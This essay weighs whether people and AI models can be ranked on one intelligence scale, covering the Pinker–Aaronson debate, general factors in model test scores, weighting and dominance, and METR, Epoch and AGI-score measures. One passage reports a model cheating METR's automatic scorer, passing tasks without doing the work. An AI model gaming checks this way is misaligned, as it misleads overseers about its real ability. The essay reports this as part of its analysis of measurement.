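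Yudkowsky says that a chimp couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot. The editor of a physics journal could, and would have good reason to use a scale that puts them far apart. Someone who wanted to know how much evolution had to change to turn an ape into a physicist would have equally good reason to use a scale that puts them close together.

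## Whether people and machines can be ranked on one scale

Einstein and the village idiot have the same kind of brain, but a computer works quite differently. It may excel at things most people find hard and fail at things a child can do. Some writers conclude that people and machines can't be ranked on one scale. The New Atlantis reports an argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, that intelligence has more than one dimension and so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

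### Pinker on g and superpowers

Steven Pinker took a similar view in 2022, in two exchanges with Aaronson. He defends g as a way to study how people differ, and suspects that it reflects how efficiently a person's brain works overall, but he thinks it is irrelevant to AI. Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes Pinker's comparison of g to the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension and sound systems too, so a buyer can learn a lot from one rating. But an engineer can't learn from it how engines work, and imagining a car with an enormous rating won't help her build one.

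Pinker adds that if superintelligence just means very high IQ scores, we have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could repeat far longer strings of digits than any person could remember, and he says that old programs also beat people at vocabulary questions, analogies and puzzles about shapes. He probably exaggerates, since a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s solved analogies between shapes only about as well as a typical high-school pupil. But the digit example is enough to make his point. People who can remember long strings of digits tend to reason a little better than average, so a psychologist can use a digit test to learn something about a person's reasoning, but not about a program's.

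Pinker also compares superintelligence to a superpower. No single kind of advanced body could give someone all of Superman's abilities, such as flying, seeing through walls and freezing things with his breath. Steroids make athletes stronger and faster, but no dose would make them fly. Engineers used different technologies to build machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, and Pinker expects that different kinds of thinking will also need different technologies.

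In the earlier exchange, which Aaronson also published, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team that wants to win would be stupid for a team that wants to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that we should expect only "better and better gadgets".

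This conclusion doesn't follow from the basketball example. A coach who understands the game can work out a strategy for either set of rules, and could probably also lose on purpose convincingly. The same ability may have produced all of these different strategies.

Developments since 2022 only partly support Pinker's view. AlphaFold is the kind of specialised gadget he expected. Language models are harder for him to explain, because the same model can draft a contract, write a program and prove a theorem. He could reply that all these tasks consist of producing text, and that the model wouldn't be much help with a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

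### Extending g beyond people

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, argued against Pinker from his own views. As Aaronson relays her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness, so it seems to measure something real. She saw no reason why it should stop making sense just above the highest level any human has reached. She claimed only that we could extend g well beyond the human range, not to infinity. Aaronson notes that Shane Legg discussed the same question at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

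Extending g to machines, however, is different from extending it upwards. People with long legs tend to have long arms and big feet, so we could calculate a general factor of body size as psychologists calculate g. If a man grew to three metres, the factor would probably still describe him fairly well. It would describe a kangaroo badly, because kangaroos have huge feet and short arms, and it wouldn't describe a snake at all. Constantin seems right about a person who was more able than anyone before in the usual human ways. To apply her argument to machines, we would need to know whether abilities correlate in machines as they do in people.

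Researchers have tried to find out whether people and machines can be ranked on one scale by analysing AI models' test results as they would people's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in models' results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Both figures are higher than the roughly 46% that psychologists typically find in people.

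But a strong factor may not mean that the models share a general ability. If we tested children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet would spell better, simply because they were older. In the same way, newer models tend to do better than older ones at everything, because companies design each model to improve on the last. Many models also learn from much the same text.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reduces the effect of age by analysing models from different periods separately. On four tests, the strongest factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024. For models from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun training them to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. This could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

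Even if abilities were perfectly correlated across machines, that wouldn't be enough to rank machines and people on one scale. Nearly everyone who can solve a hard algebra problem can also count the chairs in a photograph. We can't assume the same of a machine that solves the problem, even if the models that are best at algebra are also best at law exams.

### Recognising something smarter than von Neumann

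Aaronson's own defence of superintelligence doesn't depend on g. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. By this standard a perpetual motion machine is coherent, although physics rules it out. A square circle isn't, because someone asked to make one wouldn't know what to make. Pinker had said that we could recognise a superintelligence if we saw one, and Aaronson replied that the only remaining question was then whether anyone could build it.

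Pinker didn't accept this test. He pointed out that he could also claim to recognise a square circle, by checking that it had four equal perpendicular sides and that all its points were the same distance from the centre. He thought what matters is whether "superintelligence" corresponds to a single actual phenomenon, which is a different objection from saying that the word means nothing.

Aaronson says he would recognise a superintelligence if it had such understanding and insight that John von Neumann would seem, beside it, like an ordinary person beside von Neumann. Von Neumann did important work in mathematics, quantum theory, economics and the design of computers. George Pólya, who taught him, recalled that if he mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to bring him the full solution as soon as the lecture ended. If a machine could as quickly bring von Neumann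 solutions to problems he had tried and failed to solve, in all his subjects, we would have good reason to call it smarter than he was, without needing a unit of intelligence.

The analogy assumes there is room above von Neumann. An adult easily beats a small child at noughts and crosses, but nobody can be that much better than the adult, because a careful adult never loses. The same may be true of chess. A player rated as far above Magnus Carlsen as he is above a beginner would allow him no more than one draw in about 80,000 games. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, perhaps not even a perfect player could hold him to so few.

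Aaronson gives reasons to think understanding has more room for improvement than chess. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry and run on very little energy. Evolution also didn't select our ancestors for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if brains that developed under these limits were close to the best possible thinkers, but the limits don't show how much better a machine could be.

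He answers the comparison with superpowers by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told about a future device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic objects that these abilities are so different that it makes no sense to bundle them into one machine. The sceptic would have been wrong, because a single machine can do all of these things by processing digits. Abilities can therefore share a mechanism that nobody has thought of yet.

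Some abilities have no common basis. Flying and seeing through walls, for example, still need different machines. Pinker mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, and said that even driving had turned out to be much harder for computers than he would have guessed. Aaronson thinks the sceptic could have given sensible advice to engineers with a century of work ahead of them, but would still have been mistaken to call the device incoherent.

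### Realists and pluralists

Pinker and Aaronson disagree partly about whether intelligence is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views on this. At one end, realists believe that all intelligent systems carry out a single universal process more or less well, that scientists can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. At the other end, pluralists believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, that we can understand each only in its own surroundings, and that comparisons between different systems are impossible or meaningless. Most researchers never say which view they hold, but it affects how they interpret evidence. When a model improves at many tasks at once, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while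 a pluralist sees a program that has absorbed more patterns from its training data.

One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which tracks how far and in which directions it has walked and uses this to head straight home across bare ground. This method would work badly in a forest, which has obstacles and plenty of landmarks, so pluralists conclude that no way of finding home is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same problem with different methods. Pluralists answer that it looks like the same problem only to an outside observer who describes it in human terms.

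But an outside observer's description may be enough for a comparison. If we put an ant and a small robot 50 metres from the nest, we can measure which one ends up closer to it. The result doesn't depend on how the ant sees its situation. Some pluralists would object that a fair comparison has to include each creature's own body and surroundings, so we end up comparing each creature only with itself. That objection would also rule out comparing two people, since no two people have had the same surroundings.

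Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of pluralism. If every way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent is uninformative. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how innovative it is compared with them. These properties seem worth studying, but asking which of two systems is more dangerous still means comparing them.

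People can also combine the two views. A researcher might believe there is a universal process but test mathematics and conversation separately, because nobody yet knows how to measure the process itself.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise the idea that AI is moving along a line from below human level to above it. They call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

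It shifts because people used to regard chess as a high point of human intellect, then lost interest in it as a test once machines could play it well. This is the weakest of the three complaints, because people may have learned from the machines that a system can play excellent chess without being able to do much else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the human standard for general intelligence may be unprincipled because it favours whatever our species is good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard and not apes. People can keep very little in mind at once and can't do two difficult tasks at the same time. We also depend on our surroundings more than we notice, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that criticising a language model because it can't work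 in a desert without power would be like a dolphin criticising us for our poor echolocation. That seems fair for intelligence in general, but an employer who needs someone to run an office has good reason to care about what people do in offices.

One proposal is to describe minds as familiar or strange, depending on how closely they resemble our own. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met. With familiar minds, we can usually guess one ability from another. If a man mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle, we would worry about his eyesight or his brain, and we wouldn't let him drive. Image-recognition programs have made mistakes of this kind while getting thousands of other pictures right. Researchers can also make a program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

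In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that image-recognition programs that made these errors were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people couldn't see. Critics often take the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but people make strange mistakes too, as optical illusions show, and we don't conclude from them that people lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test settles whether a system has general intelligence. Both conclusions seem right, but failures add up. A system with one odd weakness may be extremely capable, but we would trust it with much less if it had a thousand and nobody could predict where the next one would be.

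### Choosing the weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that the standard is vague matters most for ranking. Suppose we list every kind of mental task, decide how much each kind matters, and combine a system's results into one number. They say that if a system scores 3.56 on one such scale, someone could always design another scale that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result.

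A small example shows how this happens. It includes a person, two machines and three kinds of task, with scores out of 100.

| Kind of task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Writing | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Household repairs | 90 | 30 | 92 |

If the three kinds of task count equally, machine A beats the person by 68.3 to 66.7. If we give mathematics a weight of 0.2, writing 0.3 and repairs 0.5, the person wins by 74 to 58. An accountant might reasonably prefer equal weights, and a landlord might reasonably prefer the second set.

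Giving every task equal weight doesn't settle the ranking either, because the scores can be combined in different ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that we might want a formula in which serious incompetence at one important task pulls down the whole score. One way to do this while still counting every task equally is to multiply the three scores and take the cube root. The person then gets 63.2 and machine A gets 61.1, so the person ranks higher.

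Rankings in real competitions can also depend on how events are scored. In 1984 the decathletes Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen each scored 8,798 points, once officials had corrected Thompson's time in the hurdles. Under new scoring tables introduced in 1985, the same performances were worth 8,847 points for Thompson and 8,832 for Hingsen, so Thompson held the world record alone.

Machine B, by contrast, does better than the person at all three kinds of task, a relation called dominance. It ranks higher whatever positive weights we choose, and also if we multiply the scores. It would still rank higher if the testers marked one of the tests on a different scale, provided that better work still got a higher mark. The comparison therefore avoids the problem of weights and most of the problems with IQ points.

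Machine B is ahead of the person whichever weights we choose, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. It scores 89 with both sets, yet it leads by 22 points with equal weights and by 15 with the others. More extreme weights could bring the lead close to 2 points or close to 55.

Kelly's argument fails for the same reason. He is right that intelligence has several dimensions, but that doesn't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. A machine that did better than every human on every dimension would clearly be smarter than humans.

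Strict dominance is rare, but we can often rank a machine and a person without it. Suppose a third machine scored 95, 80 and 85. It is slightly worse than the person at repairs, so it doesn't dominate, but the person comes out ahead only if repairs count for more than two thirds of the total. Anyone who gives each kind of task at least a fifth of the weight has to rank this machine first. The economist Amartya Sen recommended a similar approach to comparing how unequal two societies are, which is to accept a ranking only when all the reasonable measures agree.

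### Whether a whale is larger than a person

Size has several dimensions, yet people still call one thing larger than another. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses this comparison to answer the argument that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. It quotes a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which asks whether a machine with "human-level largeness" would need the height, volume or weight of the average human, since people vary in all three and largeness could be measured in infinitely many ways. If the argument against superintelligence were sound, the same reasoning would show that no machine could be larger than a person, but cranes are.

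This is a very good reply to Kelly, but it is less effective against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because "larger" also stops working when its dimensions give different rankings. A giraffe is much taller than a hippopotamus but usually weighs less, and there is no further fact about which is really larger. Even when one animal is clearly larger, how much larger depends on the dimension. A blue whale 25 metres long might weigh 105 tonnes, about 15 times the length of a person and about 1,500 times the weight.

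The post that quotes the spoof defines AGI as the point when we can no longer find any way AI is less capable than people. It accepts that this point may be hard to identify, just as nobody could name the day a growing baby becomes smarter than a chimp.

This definition requires dominance, or something very close to it, and even people don't dominate chimps. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimp, Ayumu, beat university students at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen. Two people later did about as well after practising the task. The post concedes that chimps may be smarter in a few ways, but says that at some point this stops mattering. People can irrigate deserts and wipe out diseases, and chimps survive because we let them.

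One reader replied that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us, however skilled they become. They may learn to avoid their weak points, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something very big will still run into some of those weak points. If the reader is right, no machine will ever dominate people on every task. We can still ask whether a machine would dominate people on the tasks that matter for some purpose. That would require agreeing on a list of tasks, which is easier than agreeing on exact weights.

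### The claim that machines are already there

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who between them work on philosophy, linguistics and computer science, published a comment in Nature arguing that language models already have general intelligence, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that no test gives a "bright line", and that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

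In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that the four researchers consider. The lowest includes adequate conversation. Other researchers at San Diego had found in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level work in several subjects. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. The four researchers say the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we call individual people intelligent on much weaker evidence.

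The four researchers argue mainly from fairness. No person can do every mental task, and people have false memories and make confident mistakes, so they think we shouldn't demand perfection from a machine. To critics who say that intelligence needs a body, they reply that Stephen Hawking could hardly move and nobody thought him less intelligent. They also deny that a slow learner must be less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would disagree, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

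Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed a problem with the four researchers' argument about bodies. They first describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, they dismiss the objection as a bias towards humans. In the example with three kinds of task, this would be like crossing out household repairs after seeing machine A's score. The researchers may have good reasons for leaving movement out, but they are then comparing machines with people on a shorter list of tasks.

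The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the same point as Block about stored answers, and adds that when we judge other people by their behaviour, we already know that a human brain produced it. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we would look more carefully if we knew that many people were working hard to make imitation fruit. This seems right, and it justifies testing machines more carefully than people. Maudlin goes further and says that good results alone could never be enough.

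Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in Nature, argues that the comparison treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. He thinks we know how language models work, because engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it did.

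No machine could ever pass this test, because everything a computer does can be explained by its mechanism. People would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained exactly how brains work, yet we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the better objection that models may reach the same answers as people by less reliable means. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged how trustworthy news sources were. The models often gave the same final ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed this difference. The experiment is a good example of why we can't infer one ability from another in a mind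 unlike our own.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite evidence that few companies have made much money from AI. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because a brilliant new employee may not increase profits either if nobody knows how to use her skills. They play down the models' success with unsolved mathematical problems too, arguing that it mostly came from recombining known techniques. They wrote before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which make that argument harder to make.

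Some readers objected to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the comment for slipping from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI, but considers the question a bigger problem than the argument. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that the four researchers set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. The researchers call that view coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI.

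The comment makes a good case that a machine can be general without being good at everything, even if no one can say exactly where generality begins. But its title also claims that AI has reached the human level, which requires a comparison with people. If current models have profiles like machine A's, with great strengths and serious gaps, the result will depend on which tasks we count and how much weight we give each.

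### Arguments that need only a partial scale

If we can rank some pairs of minds but not others, "human-level" may not name a stage that machines have to pass through. Suppose a machine starts with scores of 20, 30 and 10, so that the person in the example dominates it. It improves until it has machine A's scores, and some years later it has machine B's. It has gone from clearly below the person to clearly above her without ever resembling her. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a similar warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider, that we may be caught off guard if we expect machines to act just like us before they surpass us.

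The idea of a superintelligence doesn't require a scale that ranks every mind against every other, either. Aaronson's machine would outdo von Neumann at everything von Neumann was good at, and we could recognise that even if we couldn't rank a chess program against a poet. Pinker may still be right that nobody will build such a machine, or that it would need many separate inventions. These are engineering questions, and he can't settle them by pointing out that intelligence has many parts.

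The best-known argument about runaway progress depends only on a machine's skill at designing machines, not on how it ranks against people overall. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design even better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". The argument would work just as well for a machine that was superb at design but poor at other intellectual activities. No ranking of minds can tell us whether each new machine would be enough of an improvement to keep the process going.

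Claims about how fast intelligence is growing are harder to defend. Pinker complained that people compare the growth of AI to the exponential spread of a disease. We can count infected people, so we know what it means for their number to double in a week. If someone predicts that machines will become twice as intelligent every year, we have to ask what will double. We could test a more specific prediction after a year, such as that the time machines need to design a new computer chip will halve annually.

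## What current measures of people and machines count

People who claim that AI is doubling every few months usually have a particular measure in mind. Three of the most widely quoted measures are a score for ten human mental abilities, an index that combines dozens of tests, and the length of tasks a machine can complete. A newer model can do sixty times as well as an older one on one of these measures and only a fifth better on another.

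### Ten abilities worth ten points each

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed scoring machines' general intelligence out of 100 in their paper *A Definition of AGI*. The score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and each of these into narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each ten points, and adapted tests designed for people. A machine that scores 100 matches a well-educated adult and counts as an AGI.

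| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is worth ten points. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. GPT-5 scored about twice as many points as GPT-4, but that doesn't make it twice as intelligent. It gained six points for mathematics and six for hearing, and nobody has shown that these are equal gains in intelligence.

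Machines with the same total can also differ greatly in usefulness. A machine with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories, where it scored zero, would total 90, but working with it would be like working with someone who forgot each day's work overnight. A machine with nine points for every ability would also total 90, and most employers would much prefer it.

The score stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure how far a machine surpasses people. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so the later OpenAI model that produced 722 mathematical manuscripts could not score any higher.

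It is also unclear how many people would score 100. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A chemist might know the first and a political scientist the second, but few people would know both. According to the paper, well-educated people frequently have the abilities it tests, which may be true of each ability separately. But if 80% of graduates could get full marks for each ability, and the abilities were independent, only about 11% would get full marks for all ten. People who are good at one ability tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher. Still, a machine could match a typical graduate and score well below 100.

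### An index built from 41 tests

Suppose Priya gets 80% in one exam and Tom gets 40% in another. We can't tell who did better without knowing which exam was harder. But if a dozen other pupils sat both exams and nearly all of them scored much lower in Tom's, his 40% may be the better result.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models in a similar way. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch uses the models that have taken several to work out how hard each benchmark is. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

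1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates better models from worse ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. This is Rasch's model with a separate slope for each test.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model's expected score rises only from 39% to 59% as its capability goes from 140 to 150. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 25% to 72% over the same range.

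The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Epoch has put GPT-4 at 125.8, so GPT-5's score is 1.19 times as high. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 10 and 30 instead, GPT-4 would have scored 5.8, and GPT-5's score would have been about five times as high. If it had set them at 0 and 20, GPT-4 would have scored −4.2. The index would make the same predictions in all three cases. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as arbitrary and its absolute values as meaningless by themselves.

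Differences on the index mean more. According to Epoch, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If we treat the expected score on a benchmark as a chance of success, equal gains on the index multiply the odds of success by the same factor, but that factor depends on the benchmark. The 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 multiply the odds by about 7 on WeirdML and by about 160 on ARC-AGI. We could call Ann twice as able as Ben because her odds were twice his on every question, but no single ratio holds across benchmarks for these two models.

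Even the equal steps depend on Epoch's formula being right. *General capability*, a forum post about units for AI progress, compares the index to IQ, on which equal steps may not be equal increases in intelligence. It also points out that researchers tend to write new tests for whatever the latest models are beginning to do, so progress might look faster or slower if they had written different tests.

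Epoch wants the index to summarize general capability, so it gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most information about it. A model that is excellent in one field may therefore get a low score. Companies can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and some publish only their best results. Epoch runs some tests itself, which helps with selective publication, but it accepts that the index can still overestimate some models.

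### Hours of skilled work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time that people typically need for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. The version of the test that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, all related to software, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours.

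A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people, not how long they take the model. If a skilled engineer needs an hour to find a fault in a program, finding it is a one-hour task, whether the model takes thirty seconds or all night. So a model with a longer horizon may be slower than one with a shorter horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates how long each task takes a person. Typically, about four engineers attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow attempt affects less than it would affect an ordinary average. For example, times of one, two and four hours give two hours. Failed attempts are left out, however long they took, so some tasks may be harder than their times suggest. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get enough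 valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. It will succeed at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports, is therefore fifteen minutes, and this is the more relevant figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

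A model with a time horizon of one hour can usually do some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if success depended only on task length and luck.

### Two models on three measures

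The same two models look very different on the three measures.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability score | 27 | 57 | 2.1 |
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |

The horizons come from METR's January 2026 figures, and a correction in March of that year lowered its estimates for recent models somewhat. None of the three ratios measures how much smarter GPT-5 is. The first compares points on a checklist, and the second depends on where Epoch chose to put zero.

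The third ratio has a clear meaning, because 214 minutes is 61 times as long as 3.5 minutes. But it compares the lengths of tasks, so it doesn't imply a 61-fold difference in intelligence. Similarly, someone who can walk 20 miles can go ten times as far as someone who can walk 2, but we wouldn't say she was ten times as healthy.

Even on METR's own tasks, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's apparent lead, from 3.5 minutes to 214, is about six doublings, and just over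 half of them fall below 30 minutes, where a longer horizon is the weakest evidence of greater ability.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted the models' success on held-back tasks better than the standard method did, on all twelve of their measures. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score similar to Rasch's. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to the models' relative ability even where it is a poor guide to the length of task they can do. But "61 times" would then be only a difference on a scale like Epoch's that METR labels in minutes.

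Epoch's conversion between the two measures is also approximate. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain seemed to correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 24.2-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 should have made the horizon about 29 times as long, less than half the increase METR found.

### Why the newest figures are the least certain

METR can find a model's limit only if some of the test tasks are too hard for the model. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail.

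Cheating makes the problem worse, because a model may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the work. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, which differ only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. We could count cheating as failure or as resourcefulness, but either way we don't know how well the model would have done if it had tried to do the work.

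METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that models did less well at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.

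### An hour of which kind of work

The models' weakness at judgement matters because most of the tasks behind METR's best-known figures don't need much judgement. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several ways these tasks differ from ordinary work, most of which METR acknowledges. A program has to be able to score the results, so there is little room for disagreement about what counts as a good one. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. In an ordinary week, an engineer deals with a lot of disagreement, cooperation, competition, scarcity and risk of serious mistakes.

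OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on tasks from the company's own research rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' 50% horizon in October was therefore probably no more than about three hours. As a rough comparison, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for another company's model in February.

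Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He also finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI estimated the human times instead of timing people, and its researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved. But Naam seems right that an hour of work on METR's tasks is easier for a machine than an hour of ordinary research. Even so, OpenAI's agents improved fairly quickly, doubling their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

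An agent's success can depend more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the company's models. A single time horizon for "research" would combine all three kinds of work.

### What models' scores have in common

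Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, which makes it more reasonable to describe a model with one number. The general factor was stronger in models than in people both in Ilić and Gignac's study, which covered 591 models and 12 tests, and in the later study of 156 models. Epoch's index doesn't provide separate evidence of such a factor, because the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), represents each model's capability with a single number from the start.

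But the factor in models may not be the same thing as g in people. Newer models tend to do better than older ones at everything, and Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on their general factor, although the benefit shrank as models grew. The factor may therefore reflect size and training more than any single ability to reason. Adult human brains vary far less in size than models do.

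The two factors could also rank tests differently by difficulty. Most people find the simple puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 easy but could do little more than guess on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done better on the science questions than on the puzzles. One general factor can fit the people well and another can fit the models well, but a single number for each person and model cannot reproduce both patterns.

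### Giving a machine an IQ test

A person's vocabulary is a good guide to how well they reason. This is probably because most people who grow up in the same country hear many of the same words, and those who are better at working out meanings from context remember more of them. A language model has read trillions of words, so a high score on the same vocabulary test tells us much less about how well it reasons.

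Psychologists face a similar problem when they translate a test. If the French version uses rarer words than the English one, a difference in average scores may show only that one version is harder. To detect this, they check whether people with the same overall ability do equally well on each question in both languages. In a comparison of people with models, many questions would probably fail this check, because models get some questions wrong that people find easy and answer some correctly that people find hard.

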